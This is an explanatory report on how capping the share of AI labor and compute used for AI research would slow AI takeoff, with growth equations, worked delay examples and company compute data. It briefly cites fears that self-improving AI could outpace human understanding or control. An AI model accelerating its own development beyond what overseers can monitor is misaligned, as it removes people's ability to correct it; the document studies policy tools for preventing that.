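# How the speed of AI takeoff depends on the share of AI labor used for AI research

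## How AI labor feeds back into AI progress

AI takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from doing some of people's cognitive work to doing all of it better than people. Forecasters and economists disagree about how long it would last. Much of their disagreement concerns a feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research that produces better AI systems, which then do more research. To estimate how fast this loop could run, economists have borrowed the equations they use to explain innovation in ordinary industries.

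The *research share* in those equations is the fraction of a company's AI labor that goes to AI research rather than to other work, such as answering customers' questions. Managers can raise or lower it, and an agreement between companies or a law could set an upper limit, or *cap*, on it. How much a cap would slow takeoff depends on how AI labor feeds back into AI progress.

### One turn of the loop

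The loop starts with a company's chips. The company uses their computing power, or *compute*, for training and inference. Training builds a model by adjusting its internal numbers over huge amounts of data, and inference runs the finished model. When the model does useful cognitive work, inference compute becomes *AI labor*, which modellers count in human-researcher equivalents.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many human researchers OpenAI's inference compute could match. OpenAI has enough of it to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. On a set of test tasks in AI research, models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or one working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a tenfold margin of error in either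 direction. The estimate assumes that AI systems match human experts, that they cost no more to run than today's, and that all of OpenAI's inference compute goes to research. If only 5% went to research, the estimate would fall to one million, still far more than the thousands of human researchers at the leading companies.

These systems then do research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's work as a chain of steps in which researchers design an improvement, write tests to judge it, build the software to try it at scale, catch the bugs, and merge what works into a main training run. A failure at any step can hold up the rest. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, write much of the code and increasingly monitor training runs. People still decide what to work on, and very little of what the agents write is high-level planning.

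Successful research raises *algorithmic efficiency* (written A in models), which is how much AI capability or AI labor a unit of compute yields with current methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the inverse of the training compute required for a given level of capability. As one simple measure, it uses the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, at predicting text. Better algorithms cut that compute by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

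The same chips can now yield more AI labor in two ways. If the research halves the compute needed to run a model, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the chips it already owns. If the research makes training more efficient, the company can train a more capable model with the same compute, which improves each AI researcher rather than adding more of them. Chan, Winter and colleagues let AI labor grow in proportion to A in both cases. They acknowledge that this may be questionable in the second case, because it is unclear how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth.

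The loop does not necessarily speed up with each turn. Cunningham and colleagues measure each step by its *elasticity*, the percentage by which the result rises when the input rises by 1%. They multiply the elasticities along the loop, so one weak step weakens the whole loop. Suppose 1% more efficiency gave 1% more AI labor, but 1% more AI labor brought only 0.3% more discoveries because the AI researchers had to wait for chips to test their ideas. A 1% gain in efficiency would then bring only 0.3% more discoveries. Discoveries also directly make later discoveries easier or harder to find, and the growth equation has to combine the two effects.

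Chan, Winter and colleagues name four sources of friction. Good ideas get harder to find, compute and data may run short, some tasks are hard to automate, and some processes take time, such as training runs of three months or more. They weigh these against the growth of the workforce. Under full automation, today's pace of efficiency gains would multiply the number of AI researchers a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

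The loop can be fast because it runs through software. A company can put a better model to work on research almost at once, whereas more chips require factories and data centers that take years to build. In a slower loop, which Cunningham and colleagues also model, better models earn more revenue, which buys more chips. Compute that a cap pushed out of research would probably go to paying customers, and the revenue would help buy the next generation of chips.

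### What else the chips could be doing

An hour of a chip's time that goes to AI researchers is an hour that some other use goes without. Five uses compete:

- Serving customers, which means running finished models for the people and companies that pay for them.
- Training the models that the company means to release or to use itself.
- Experiments, the trial runs that test research ideas. Most of them never lead directly to a product.
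- Running AI researchers inside the company.
- Safety work, such as testing models for dangerous behavior, monitoring them in use and studying how to control them.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track compute in finer categories, with separate entries for evaluation and each of three phases of training. According to the paper, if compute for internal AI use grows faster than compute for customers, the cause is more likely to be research automation than overall company growth.

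These uses overlap, and safety research is the hardest to separate from the others. *How to pace the US frontier*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures in August 2026, divides compute into three categories: serving customers, safety research, and capabilities research, which includes training, experiments and running AI researchers. The group expects most research to mix safety with capabilities, and doubts that a regulator could tell them apart. It instead proposes requiring companies to publish what they do with their safety compute, so that any advance in capabilities would help their competitors as much as themselves.

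Compute also moves easily from one use to another. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI confined work on its new Astra model to research environments with higher security. Over the following week, in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed, compute for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Compute for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of that drop. One week at one company is limited evidence, but researchers there also told colleagues that they had found other uses for the chips. Limiting one kind of research may therefore have little effect if similar research remains unrestricted.

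### Three different shares

The share of labor in AI research can mean any of three quantities. The *share of AI labor* is the fraction of all the work done by a company's AI systems that goes into AI research. The *share of compute* is the fraction of the company's chips used for research, counting either only the chips that run AI researchers or also those used for experiments and training. The *share of research spending* is the fraction of the research budget, including salaries, that pays for running AI researchers or, in a broader version, for all compute.

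A hypothetical company has 1,000 chips and 60 human researchers. It uses 450 chips to serve customers, 150 for training, 300 for experiments, 50 to run AI researchers and 50 for safety tests. A chip costs $20,000 a year and a researcher $500,000. Each chip that runs AI systems does the work of four people. Excluding safety, the company's annual research budget is $30 million for human researchers and $10 million for the 500 chips used for training, experiments and AI researchers.

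| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI labor that goes to AI research | 50 of the 500 chips that run AI systems | 10% |
| Share of compute that runs AI researchers | 50 of 1,000 chips | 5% |
| Share of compute for AI researchers, experiments and training | 500 of 1,000 chips | 50% |
| Share of research spending on running AI researchers | $1 million of $40 million | 2.5% |
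| Share of research spending on all compute | $10 million of $40 million | 25% |

The effect of a law capping "the research share" at 5% would depend on how it defined that share. If it meant the share of chips that run AI researchers, the company would not have to change anything. If it meant the share of AI labor used for research, the company would have to move 25 of the 50 chips running AI researchers to customers. If it meant the share of compute used to improve models, the company would have to cut research from 500 chips to 50. A cap on spending could even lead the company to expand its research. To bring the cost of its AI researchers down to 2% of the research budget, it could hire 20 more people and raise the budget to $50 million without moving any chips.

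If a discovery doubles the work each chip can do, the AI researchers on those 50 chips do the work of 400 people instead of 200, but every percentage in the table stays the same. The amount of research can therefore grow while the share of AI labor used for it stays constant.

The share of research work done by AI is a separate quantity. At the hypothetical company, it is 200 of 260 researcher-equivalents, or 77%. OpenAI's count of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in its research organization is a similar measure, but it counts running time rather than work of human quality. It doesn't measure how much of OpenAI's AI labor goes to customers.

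Economists can use the spending share to estimate how much each input adds to research. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company divides its budget to get the most research for its money, an input's share of spending, written as a decimal, equals the percentage by which research effort rises when that input grows by 1%. At the invented company, 1% more AI researchers would add 0.025% to research effort. If the company budgets badly, the share still reflects what its managers believe about the value of each input. Cunningham and colleagues warn that experiments' share of compute cannot be used as their share of spending, and they found no spending data for the inference compute used to do research. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that governments consider making companies report how they split research spending between people, experiments and AI labor.

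### Takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is the time AI takes to pass between two stated levels of capability, and modellers choose different levels. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) counts takeoff as beginning when AI is able to take over a fifth of cognitive tasks without much difficulty and ending when it is able to take over all of them, whether or not anyone uses it to do so, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. AI Futures measures the time from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outdoes top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which takes 1.5 years at full speed in the group's worked example.

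By coincidence, Chan, Winter and colleagues also arrive at about 1.5 years, but they are estimating the time from the full automation of AI research to the point when progress is ten times as fast as today. Their figure holds under one set of estimates of the returns to research.

A cap's apparent effect depends on the capability levels used to measure takeoff. A cap that begins when AI automates coding does not affect the early part of Davidson's range. Progress may also be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which AI rapidly gets better at optimizing algorithms, where results are easy to check, but improves less at messier work. Takeoff would then look fast if measured by coding and slow if measured across all cognitive tasks.

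### Why anyone would limit the share

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They worried that automated AI research might improve AI faster than people could understand or control it, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and stressed that the letter requested preparation, not a change in the current pace. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who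 thinks advanced AI could wipe out humanity, complained that the letter played down the danger.

Anthropic had argued similarly in June, in *When AI builds itself*, that if AI systems can fully build their own successors, the risk of losing control over them may grow, and the methods for securing and monitoring them matter much more. Chan, Winter and colleagues add that defenses can lag behind threats even when AI speeds up the design of both. A virus spreads by itself, for example, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. They also say that any limit would delay AI's benefits, and that a badly drafted one could let a government hold back every company except a favorite.

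The letter doesn't specify a mechanism. One candidate is a cap on the share of compute used for research, which is practical because an auditor with enough access can check how a company divides its chips, and the company can still earn money from the rest. A week after the letter, AI Futures proposed setting minimums for other uses instead. A company would have to give at least, say, 70% of its compute to customers and 25% to published safety research, leaving at most 5% for training, experiments and AI researchers combined.

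## How much AI labor and compute goes to AI research now

A 5% ceiling on research compute would force deep cuts at the companies whose spending outsiders can estimate. Nearly three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 went to research and development (R&D), as did most of Anthropic's in the first half of 2026. Outsiders know much less about how much of that compute runs AI systems that do research. The few public figures date from July 2026 or later, and the companies measure different things.

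### Experiments and final training runs

The most detailed estimate covers OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, based it on financial documents that OpenAI shared with investors that September. OpenAI expected to spend $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference. It also listed $1 billion for research compute, one year's portion of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years and counted the full $2 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates training from research, so Epoch AI combined them into $5 billion of R&D compute.

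Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs that produced released models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. For GPT-4.5 it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, which gives a range of about $130 million to $1.2 billion. It estimated a total of about $500 million for all the models, a tenth of R&D compute spending.

The other 90% went to trial runs at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Cunningham and colleagues count all of it as experiment compute, so the category covers more than tests of research ideas.

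*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) applied the same method to MiniMax and Z.ai. These two Chinese companies disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
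| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher share of spending on final training runs depends largely on one model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models the share falls to 12.2%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the research behind those models. Companies that trail the leaders might need fewer experiments, since they can copy methods that already work, and so spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's.

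All these shares are shares of spending. Chips sit idle more often during research than during a final training run, because experiments fail, wait for one another or need debugging. Research therefore accounts for a smaller share of chip operations than of compute spending, and a cap on its share of operations would be looser than a cap at the same percentage of spending.

The industry has also grown rapidly since 2024. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, more than seven times its 2024 total. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

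Anthropic gave a newer split in October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US companies file before selling shares to the public. It spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of this went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers.

### Compute that runs AI researchers

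AI agents probably did little research in 2024, so the older estimates don't show how much compute agents use now. OpenAI gave a first indication when it launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026. In a passage that Cunningham and colleagues quote, the company reported that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding inference (running models that write code for its own staff) had grown a hundredfold in six months.

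That growth factor doesn't give the share. Coding inference could have grown from 0.01% of research compute in January to 1% in July, or from 0.1% to 10%. Any starting share up to 1% fits the statement, because a share can't exceed 100%. A 5% cap on coding inference would have no effect on a company at 1%, but a company at 10% would have to halve its coding inference.

This growth can't last either. A hundredfold rise in six months means doubling about every four weeks. At that rate, even if coding inference used only 1% of OpenAI's research compute in July, it would use all of it by the following January.

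The missing level also limits how economists can use the growth figure. Cunningham and colleagues measure growth in research effort as an average of the growth in each input, weighted by its share of spending. They had no spending share for AI researchers, so they left out the hundredfold growth and assumed that research effort triples each year, roughly as fast as staff and chips. If AI researchers already take a large part of research spending, effort is more than tripling each year.

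Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 17, 2026) covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that from July 13 to 20, AI-driven R&D used about 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute and safety work used about 6%.

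These are shares of R&D compute at one company in one week. "AI-driven" R&D could also include the experiments that agents start, not just running AI researchers. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if companies coordinate on the pace of AI development.

Growth models instead need the share of all AI labor that goes to research, and Anthropic's figures allow a rough guess. If two-thirds of its compute goes to R&D and one-third to customers, in line with the filing, AI-driven research would use 8% of its compute (12% of two-thirds). Running AI systems for research and customers together would use about 41%, and research would account for about a fifth of that. The guess combines half a year of spending with one week of compute use. It is too high if the 12% includes experiments, and too low if customers receive much less than a third of compute.

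The 8% falls within the 5–10% of compute that the leading company uses to run AI researchers in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario that AI Futures published in 2025. In the forecast, the company also uses 35% for experiments and 20% to generate training data. By the same rough arithmetic, safety work would take 4% of Anthropic's total compute. AI Futures has since proposed a minimum of 25% for published safety research, which would be about six times as much.

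### Shares of tasks and of code

The companies have published more about how much of the work AI does. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure for the share of its R&D work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic says Claude "leads" this work (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

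AI agents' share of research tasks can be very different from their share of compute. Suppose a team finishes 100 tasks in a week. Agents fix 26 software bugs by themselves, using a few chip-hours for each. Researchers direct the other 74 tasks, including several trial training runs that each use thousands of chip-hours. The agents led 26% of the tasks, but those tasks used well under 1% of the compute.

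The task share and the compute share can also change separately. If staff stop checking each step of an agent's work, the task share rises even though the agent uses no more chips. Having agents try ten solutions to each problem instead of one raises the compute share without increasing the number of tasks they finish. The task share also depends on whether a company counts every task once or weights each by the hours a person would need to do it.

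A cap on compute might not limit the share of research that AI leads, because more efficient models can do more tasks on the same chips.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, also from September 2026, contains the agent-workday count and other measures. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), these other measures include staff productivity, the speed of experiments and the use of coding agents for different research tasks. OpenAI also reported how often agents succeed, and how often people have to step in, on tasks of different lengths. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has proposed a level at which any of its measures would trigger a limit.

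AI's share of coding is easier to measure than its share of research. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite a figure of 50% for new code at Google. But more code doesn't mean proportionally more progress. Cunningham and colleagues report that the lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer each day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic's engineers estimated their own productivity gain at about fourfold, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely an overestimate. In a wider survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

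The pace of AI progress has risen less than the volume of code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed Anthropic's internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR's researchers believe that AI accounts for much of the increase.

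### The workforce that inference compute could support

Much more AI labor would be available if AI systems matched human experts. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's 10 trillion tokens a day would then be equivalent to 2 million to 200 million researchers, depending on how many tokens a model needs for one researcher-day of work.

| Tokens per researcher-day | Equivalent number of researchers |
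|---|---|
| 50,000 | 200 million |
| 500,000 | 20 million |
| 5 million | 2 million |

The middle row uses the number of tokens models wrote on a set of test tasks, about 17 per second. Matching a day of expert work may take more or fewer tokens. If each token from an expert-level system took ten times as much compute as a token does today, every number in the right-hand column would fall by a factor of ten.

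These numbers are for a company that uses no AI labor to serve customers. If research received a fifth of inference compute, as in the rough guess for Anthropic, a company with OpenAI's capacity could run the equivalent of 4 million expert researchers, with a range from 400,000 to 40 million. A cap that lowered the share from 20% to 5% would cut that workforce to a quarter, whichever number in the range is right. Modelers can therefore estimate the percentage by which a cap would reduce AI research labor much better than the number of AI researchers that would remain.

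Current use is far smaller. OpenAI's research organization uses 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday. If it has a few thousand people, that amounts to roughly ten thousand workdays of agent running time each day.

### What companies don't publish

Cunningham and colleagues identify the largest data gaps as how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside AI companies, how research spending is divided among inputs, and how much AI contributes directly to discoveries. Without these data, economists can't tell how close AI research is to speeding itself up. The table lists the main data Cunningham and colleagues request alongside the available evidence, including what Anthropic has published since.

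| Quantity | Evidence available | Data that companies could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of new models | Uncertain outside estimates for models since 2024 | Compute used to train each model |
| Human researchers | Total staff growth of two- to threefold a year at leading companies, 2023–2025 | Numbers of researchers and engineers, by seniority |
| Experiment compute | Estimates of its share of R&D compute at a few companies | Spending over time, by type of research |
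| Inference compute for research | OpenAI's 100-fold growth; Anthropic's 12% for one week | Spending over time, by type of research |
| Total R&D spending | Estimates of the compute part for several companies | Annual totals, with an index of input prices |
| AI's contribution to research | Staff surveys, code counts and benchmarks | Share of technical advances that AI produced; AI's results on real training problems |

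The price index matters because the price of compute falls quickly while wages don't. If spending doubles and chip prices halve, a company that spends mostly on chips gets far more than twice the research inputs. No existing index fits AI research, so the companies would have to build their own.

It is also unclear how well AI labor can replace experiment compute. Companies could randomly assign teams different amounts of labor and compute and compare their progress, but this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

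Chan, Padarath and colleagues think companies could track some of this fairly easily, including the number of researchers, the distribution of compute, and the share of R&D spending that goes to compute. A rise in that share could be a sign that AI is replacing human labor. To track the distribution of compute, companies would first need a system for classifying each computing job by purpose.

Companies also have a commercial reason to withhold these numbers, because competitors could learn from them which methods work. Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend that governments develop confidential reporting, perhaps with published totals for the whole industry. In the meantime, outside groups can use public sources to estimate how companies divide their compute, as Epoch AI did for OpenAI.

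Much can remain secret even when a company opens its records to outsiders. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic explained that the information could help other AI developers move faster. Some of the redactions are hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

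## The basic growth equation with a research share in it

Several recent models of AI progress use an equation that an economist wrote for human researchers. In this equation, the effect of cutting the share of AI labor used for AI research depends on the proportion of the cut, not on the starting level. Cutting the share from 20% to 10% has the same effect as cutting it from 10% to 5%. Outsiders can therefore work out how much longer AI progress would take if companies cut the share by a given proportion, even though they can only guess what the share is.

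### Jones's equation for research

Charles Jones published the equation in 1995, in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Many growth models of the time implied that an economy with more researchers would keep growing faster. Jones, in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, summarizes the 1995 argument: data from industrialized countries contradict that prediction, and the long-run growth rate depends on things like population growth instead. In the notation that modelers of AI progress now use, the equation is:

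dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Jones used A for the stock of ideas in the whole economy. In models of AI, A is algorithmic efficiency, and the left-hand side is the speed at which efficiency rises. L is research labor, measured in researchers. The constant δ (delta) converts research labor into progress.

The parallelization exponent λ (lambda) determines how much faster progress gets when more researchers work at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ = 1, but raises it by only about 41% if λ = 0.5, because 2 to the power 0.5 is about 1.41. Economists usually expect a value below 1, since researchers duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating. They call this the "stepping on toes" effect.

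The fishing-out exponent β (beta) determines how quickly new improvements become harder to find. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate, or percentage rise in efficiency per month:

growth rate = δ L^λ A^(−β)

If β is above zero, the same researchers achieve a smaller percentage gain each month as A rises. With β = 1, every doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate they achieve. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that AI researchers have already used up some of the easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data. The best-known example of the effect is in computer chips. Manufacturers doubled the density of their chips about every two years for decades, but Jones (2021) reports in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that by the end of the period each doubling took 18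 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s.

Jones also includes a research share, the fraction of the population that works in research, and keeps it constant. A higher share gives the economy more ideas at every date, but it doesn't make the number of ideas grow faster in the long run, because the number of researchers still grows only as fast as the population. Suppose a country permanently halves its research share while its population grows by 1% a year. After about 70 years the population has doubled, and the country has as many researchers as it had before the cut. By this arithmetic, the country ends up about 70 years behind where it would have been, and the lag stays that size.

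If an AI company has a fixed number of chips, its research workforce grows only when its algorithms improve, so cutting the research share also slows the workforce's growth.

### Putting the share into the equation

The amount of AI labor that goes to research is the product of three numbers:

L = s C A

Here C is inference compute, A is the work each chip does, and s is the share of AI labor used for AI research. The hypothetical company described earlier uses 10% of its AI labor for AI research and runs AI systems on 500 chips, each of which does the work of four people, so L is 0.1 × 500 × 4, or 200 researchers.

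Modelers usually don't write the research share as a separate variable. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes L = CA, where C is only the compute devoted to AI research (sC in the notation used here). Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, divide effective inference compute by the compute needed to run one AI researcher, and note in a footnote that the divisor could include the research share. Chan, Winter and colleagues multiply A by a single constant that covers both chips and share. Writing s separately doesn't alter any of these models, but it makes it possible to ask what happens when s changes.

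Substituting sCA for L gives the equation that the rest of the analysis needs:

dA/dt = δ (sC)^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The exponent on A now has three parts. The 1 represents proportional growth, in which a given percentage gain is a larger absolute gain when A is larger. The λ appears because higher efficiency means more AI researchers, and the −β appears because each further percentage gain is harder to find. The share and the number of chips are also raised to the power λ, but they appear only in the part of the equation that does not change as A rises.

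### When progress speeds itself up

Dividing by A again gives the growth rate once AI systems do all the research:

growth rate = δ (sC)^λ A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent on A is positive and each gain in efficiency makes the next percentage gain come sooner. If λ is smaller than β, each gain makes the next one come later, so progress continues but keeps slowing. If they are equal, efficiency grows at a constant percentage rate.

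Economists express the same condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates when r is above 1. As Ho and Whitfill explain in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), doubling research input eventually raises efficiency by a factor of 2 to the power r. With r = 1.5, doubling the number of researchers eventually makes algorithms 2.8 times as efficient. The same chips can then run 2.8 times as many AI researchers, which is more than the initial doubling. With r = 0.5, efficiency rises by a factor of only 1.4, so the workforce grows by less each time and the acceleration dies out.

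*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) derives the same threshold and concludes that returns above 1 are plausible but that the evidence is inconclusive. Ord uses r for the whole exponent 1+λ−β instead of the ratio λ/β. Both versions of r pass 1 at the same point but otherwise differ. With λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, the ratio is 1.5 and Ord's exponent is 1.25.

When r is above 1, the equation implies that efficiency becomes infinite at a definite date, because each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. Modelers use the equation for the period before some limit slows growth, much as biologists use exponential growth to model the early spread of bacteria.

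### What a smaller share does

To find how long AI takes to reach a given level of efficiency, Ord splits the climb into many tiny gains. The time for each gain is its size divided by the speed of progress at that point, and adding up all the times gives the total. For the equation above, the total time from a starting level A₀ to a later level A₁ is:

t = [A₀^(β−λ) − A₁^(β−λ)] / [δ (sC)^λ (λ−β)]

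The formula holds whenever λ and β differ. The share appears in it once, in the term (sC)^λ. If a company changes its share from s₀ to s₁ and keeps everything else the same, it multiplies the time by:

delay factor = (s₀/s₁)^λ

The factor doesn't depend on the number of chips, on β, or on which capability levels A₀ and A₁ a modeler chooses for measuring takeoff. A cap that applies throughout therefore slows progress by the same factor at every point, without otherwise changing its path.

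The table shows the delay factor for three cuts and three illustrative values of λ. This is arithmetic from the formula.

| New share, compared with the old one | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 1.4 | 2 | 2.6 |
| One quarter | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| One tenth | 3.2 | 10 | 25 |

The effect of a given cut therefore depends heavily on λ. A company that cut its research share to a tenth would take about three times as long to reach the same level if λ were 0.5, and 25 times as long if λ were 1.4.

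The starting share also matters because a law would normally cap the share at a fixed level, such as 5%, rather than cut it by a proportion. To estimate how much delay a cap would cause, a regulator has to know what share the company would otherwise have chosen. If Anthropic's share is about a fifth, as roughly guessed earlier, a 5% cap would cut it to a quarter of its current level. The share a company would otherwise choose may also rise, since it might want to move most of its chips to research once AI systems could do all the research. A cap that has no effect today could then cause a large delay.

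A constant cap doesn't change r, because λ and β describe how research works, not how a company divides its chips. If progress would speed itself up without the cap, it still does so under the cap, only later. Suppose a cap makes the hypothetical company move 25 of its 50 research chips to customers, so that its AI workforce falls from the equivalent of 200 people to 100. Once the remaining AI researchers have doubled A, the 25 chips do the work of 200 people again. Doubling A again raises that to 400.

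At that point, however, a workforce of 200 makes slower progress than it did at the start, because improvements are harder to find at the higher level of A. To regain the original growth rate, efficiency has to rise by a factor of (s₀/s₁)^(λ/(λ−β)), which can be large when λ is only slightly above β.

A cap could change the exponent on A only if it tightened as A rose, for example by limiting the amount of AI labor used for research instead of its share. A cap could also be strict enough to delay acceleration past anyone's planning horizon, even though growth in the equation still accelerates eventually.

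### A 17-month example

The 1.5-year estimate by Chan, Winter and colleagues starts from Ho and Whitfill's central values for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which give λ − β = 0.39 and r of about 1.39.

Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 1.31 (2^0.39), so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the previous one. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long better software takes to halve the compute needed to train a model of given ability. In effect, they assume that full automation starts at today's pace. If replacing a few thousand people with millions of AI researchers caused an immediate jump in speed, the first doubling would be shorter.

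The growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after about 8.5 doublings. To make the sum simpler, Chan, Winter and colleagues use nine, which take:

4.5 months × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

Nine doublings make algorithms 512 times as efficient. By the end, a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

The example has no cap. If a cap halved the number of chips the company runs AI researchers on throughout, the delay factor would be 2 to the power 1.40, or 2.64, and the 17 months would become about 45. The table divides the time among the nine doublings.

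| Doubling of A | Months at the full share | Months at half the share | Added months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 11.9 | 7.4 |
| 2nd | 3.4 | 9.0 | 5.6 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 6.9 | 4.3 |
| 4th | 2.0 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 6th | 1.1 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 8th | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Total | 17.2 | 45.3 | 28.1 |

(The columns may not add up exactly because of rounding.)

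The cap makes every doubling take 2.64 times as long. The early doublings are the longest, so the cap delays them most, adding 7.4 months to the first and 0.8 months to the ninth. More than 60% of the added time comes in the first three doublings, by the end of which AI systems are eight times as efficient as at the start.

The timing of a cap therefore matters as much as its size. If regulators took 10.5 months to agree on the cap and put it into force, the company would have completed three doublings by then, and the same cap would add about 11 months instead of 28. The cap would also give regulators little extra time to study the most capable systems, because the ninth doubling would still take less than six weeks.

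In each month under a temporary cap, the company makes as much progress as it would otherwise make in 0.38 months. Each capped month therefore delays all later progress by 0.62 months, or about 19 days, no matter when it falls. A one-year cap would postpone later doublings by about seven and a half months.

The gap looks much larger when measured by capability. After 17 months, the company without a cap has made its algorithms 512 times as efficient, while the company at half the share has made them only about three times as efficient. The capped company needs about 31 months to get back to the growth rate it had on the day the cap began. But it passes through the same stages and reaches the 512-fold level at 45 months. In the equation, efficiency becomes infinite after about 19 months without the cap and about 50 months with it.

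### Why the value of λ is doubtful

The delay of 28 months depends on λ = 1.40, which is unusually high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.64 times as fast, as if they helped each other more than they duplicated each other's work. Tadepalli, Ord, and Whitfill and Wu all restrict λ to 1 or less, though Jones allows any positive value. Published values for other kinds of research are lower still. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 for the economy as a whole, and *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, starts from an estimate of about 0.4 for human work on the chess program Stockfish.

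Ho and Whitfill call an exponent above 1 unrealistic. They say they have too little data to estimate λ and β separately, and hope that the ratio, r, is more reliable. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) shows why the ratio is easier to measure. When research input and efficiency both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of input. Many pairs of λ and β give the same ratio, so data from steady growth can't be used to estimate them separately.

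The ratio r is enough to forecast whether AI progress will speed itself up, but not to predict the effect of a cap on the research share. If λ were 0.70 and β 0.505, r would still be about 1.39, but halving the share would multiply the time by only 1.6 instead of 2.64. Two modelers could therefore agree about the chance of an intelligence explosion and still disagree about whether a cap is worthwhile. The section on estimates of research returns repeats the 17-month example with other values.

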